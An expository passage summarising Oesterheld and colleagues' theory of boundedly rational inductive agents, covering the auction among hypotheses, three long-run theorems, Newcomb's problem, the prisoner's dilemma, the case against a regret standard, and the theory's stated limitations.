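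Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypothesis i also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so it can always eventually afford another test. But the total allowance per round shrinks to 0, so the agent's average overestimate also shrinks to 0.

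The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If it could run within the hypotheses' time limit, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

Three theorems describe how these agents behave in the long run:

- If an efficient program can identify an option in each round and a reward which that option guarantees, the agent's average reward is at least the average guarantee.
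- If an option's rewards look random to the agent and have known averages, the agent does at least as well as those averages. For example, it learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to a remote binary digit of π, and to prefer the digit to a sure 0.4.
- Two such agents that play a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself.

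The first theorem shows that the agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The third shows that they can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But they can also settle very close to mutual defection, so the theory doesn't predict which will happen.

The first theorem also covers a problem that no logically omniscient agent can solve. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if A's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew each option's value would choose the second option exactly when it didn't choose that option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

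A more common standard for learning agents is low regret, where regret is the difference between the reward another option would have given and the reward the agent received. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because of a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent chooses option 1 with probability p, that option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 is worth p/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 gets 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while one that always chooses option 2 has no regret but gets only 1/4.

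As with logical inductors, the main limitation is that an agent can meet both conditions and still choose badly in any finite number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could settle what odds to accept in practice on a claim like Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent also considers only the current round's reward, and it can test hypotheses less and less often but can't stop testing them. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a disastrous act, the agent eventually has to try that act. The agent's estimates also aren't credences in sentences, and it is an open question whether a modified criterion could make them cohere as a logical inductor's prices do.
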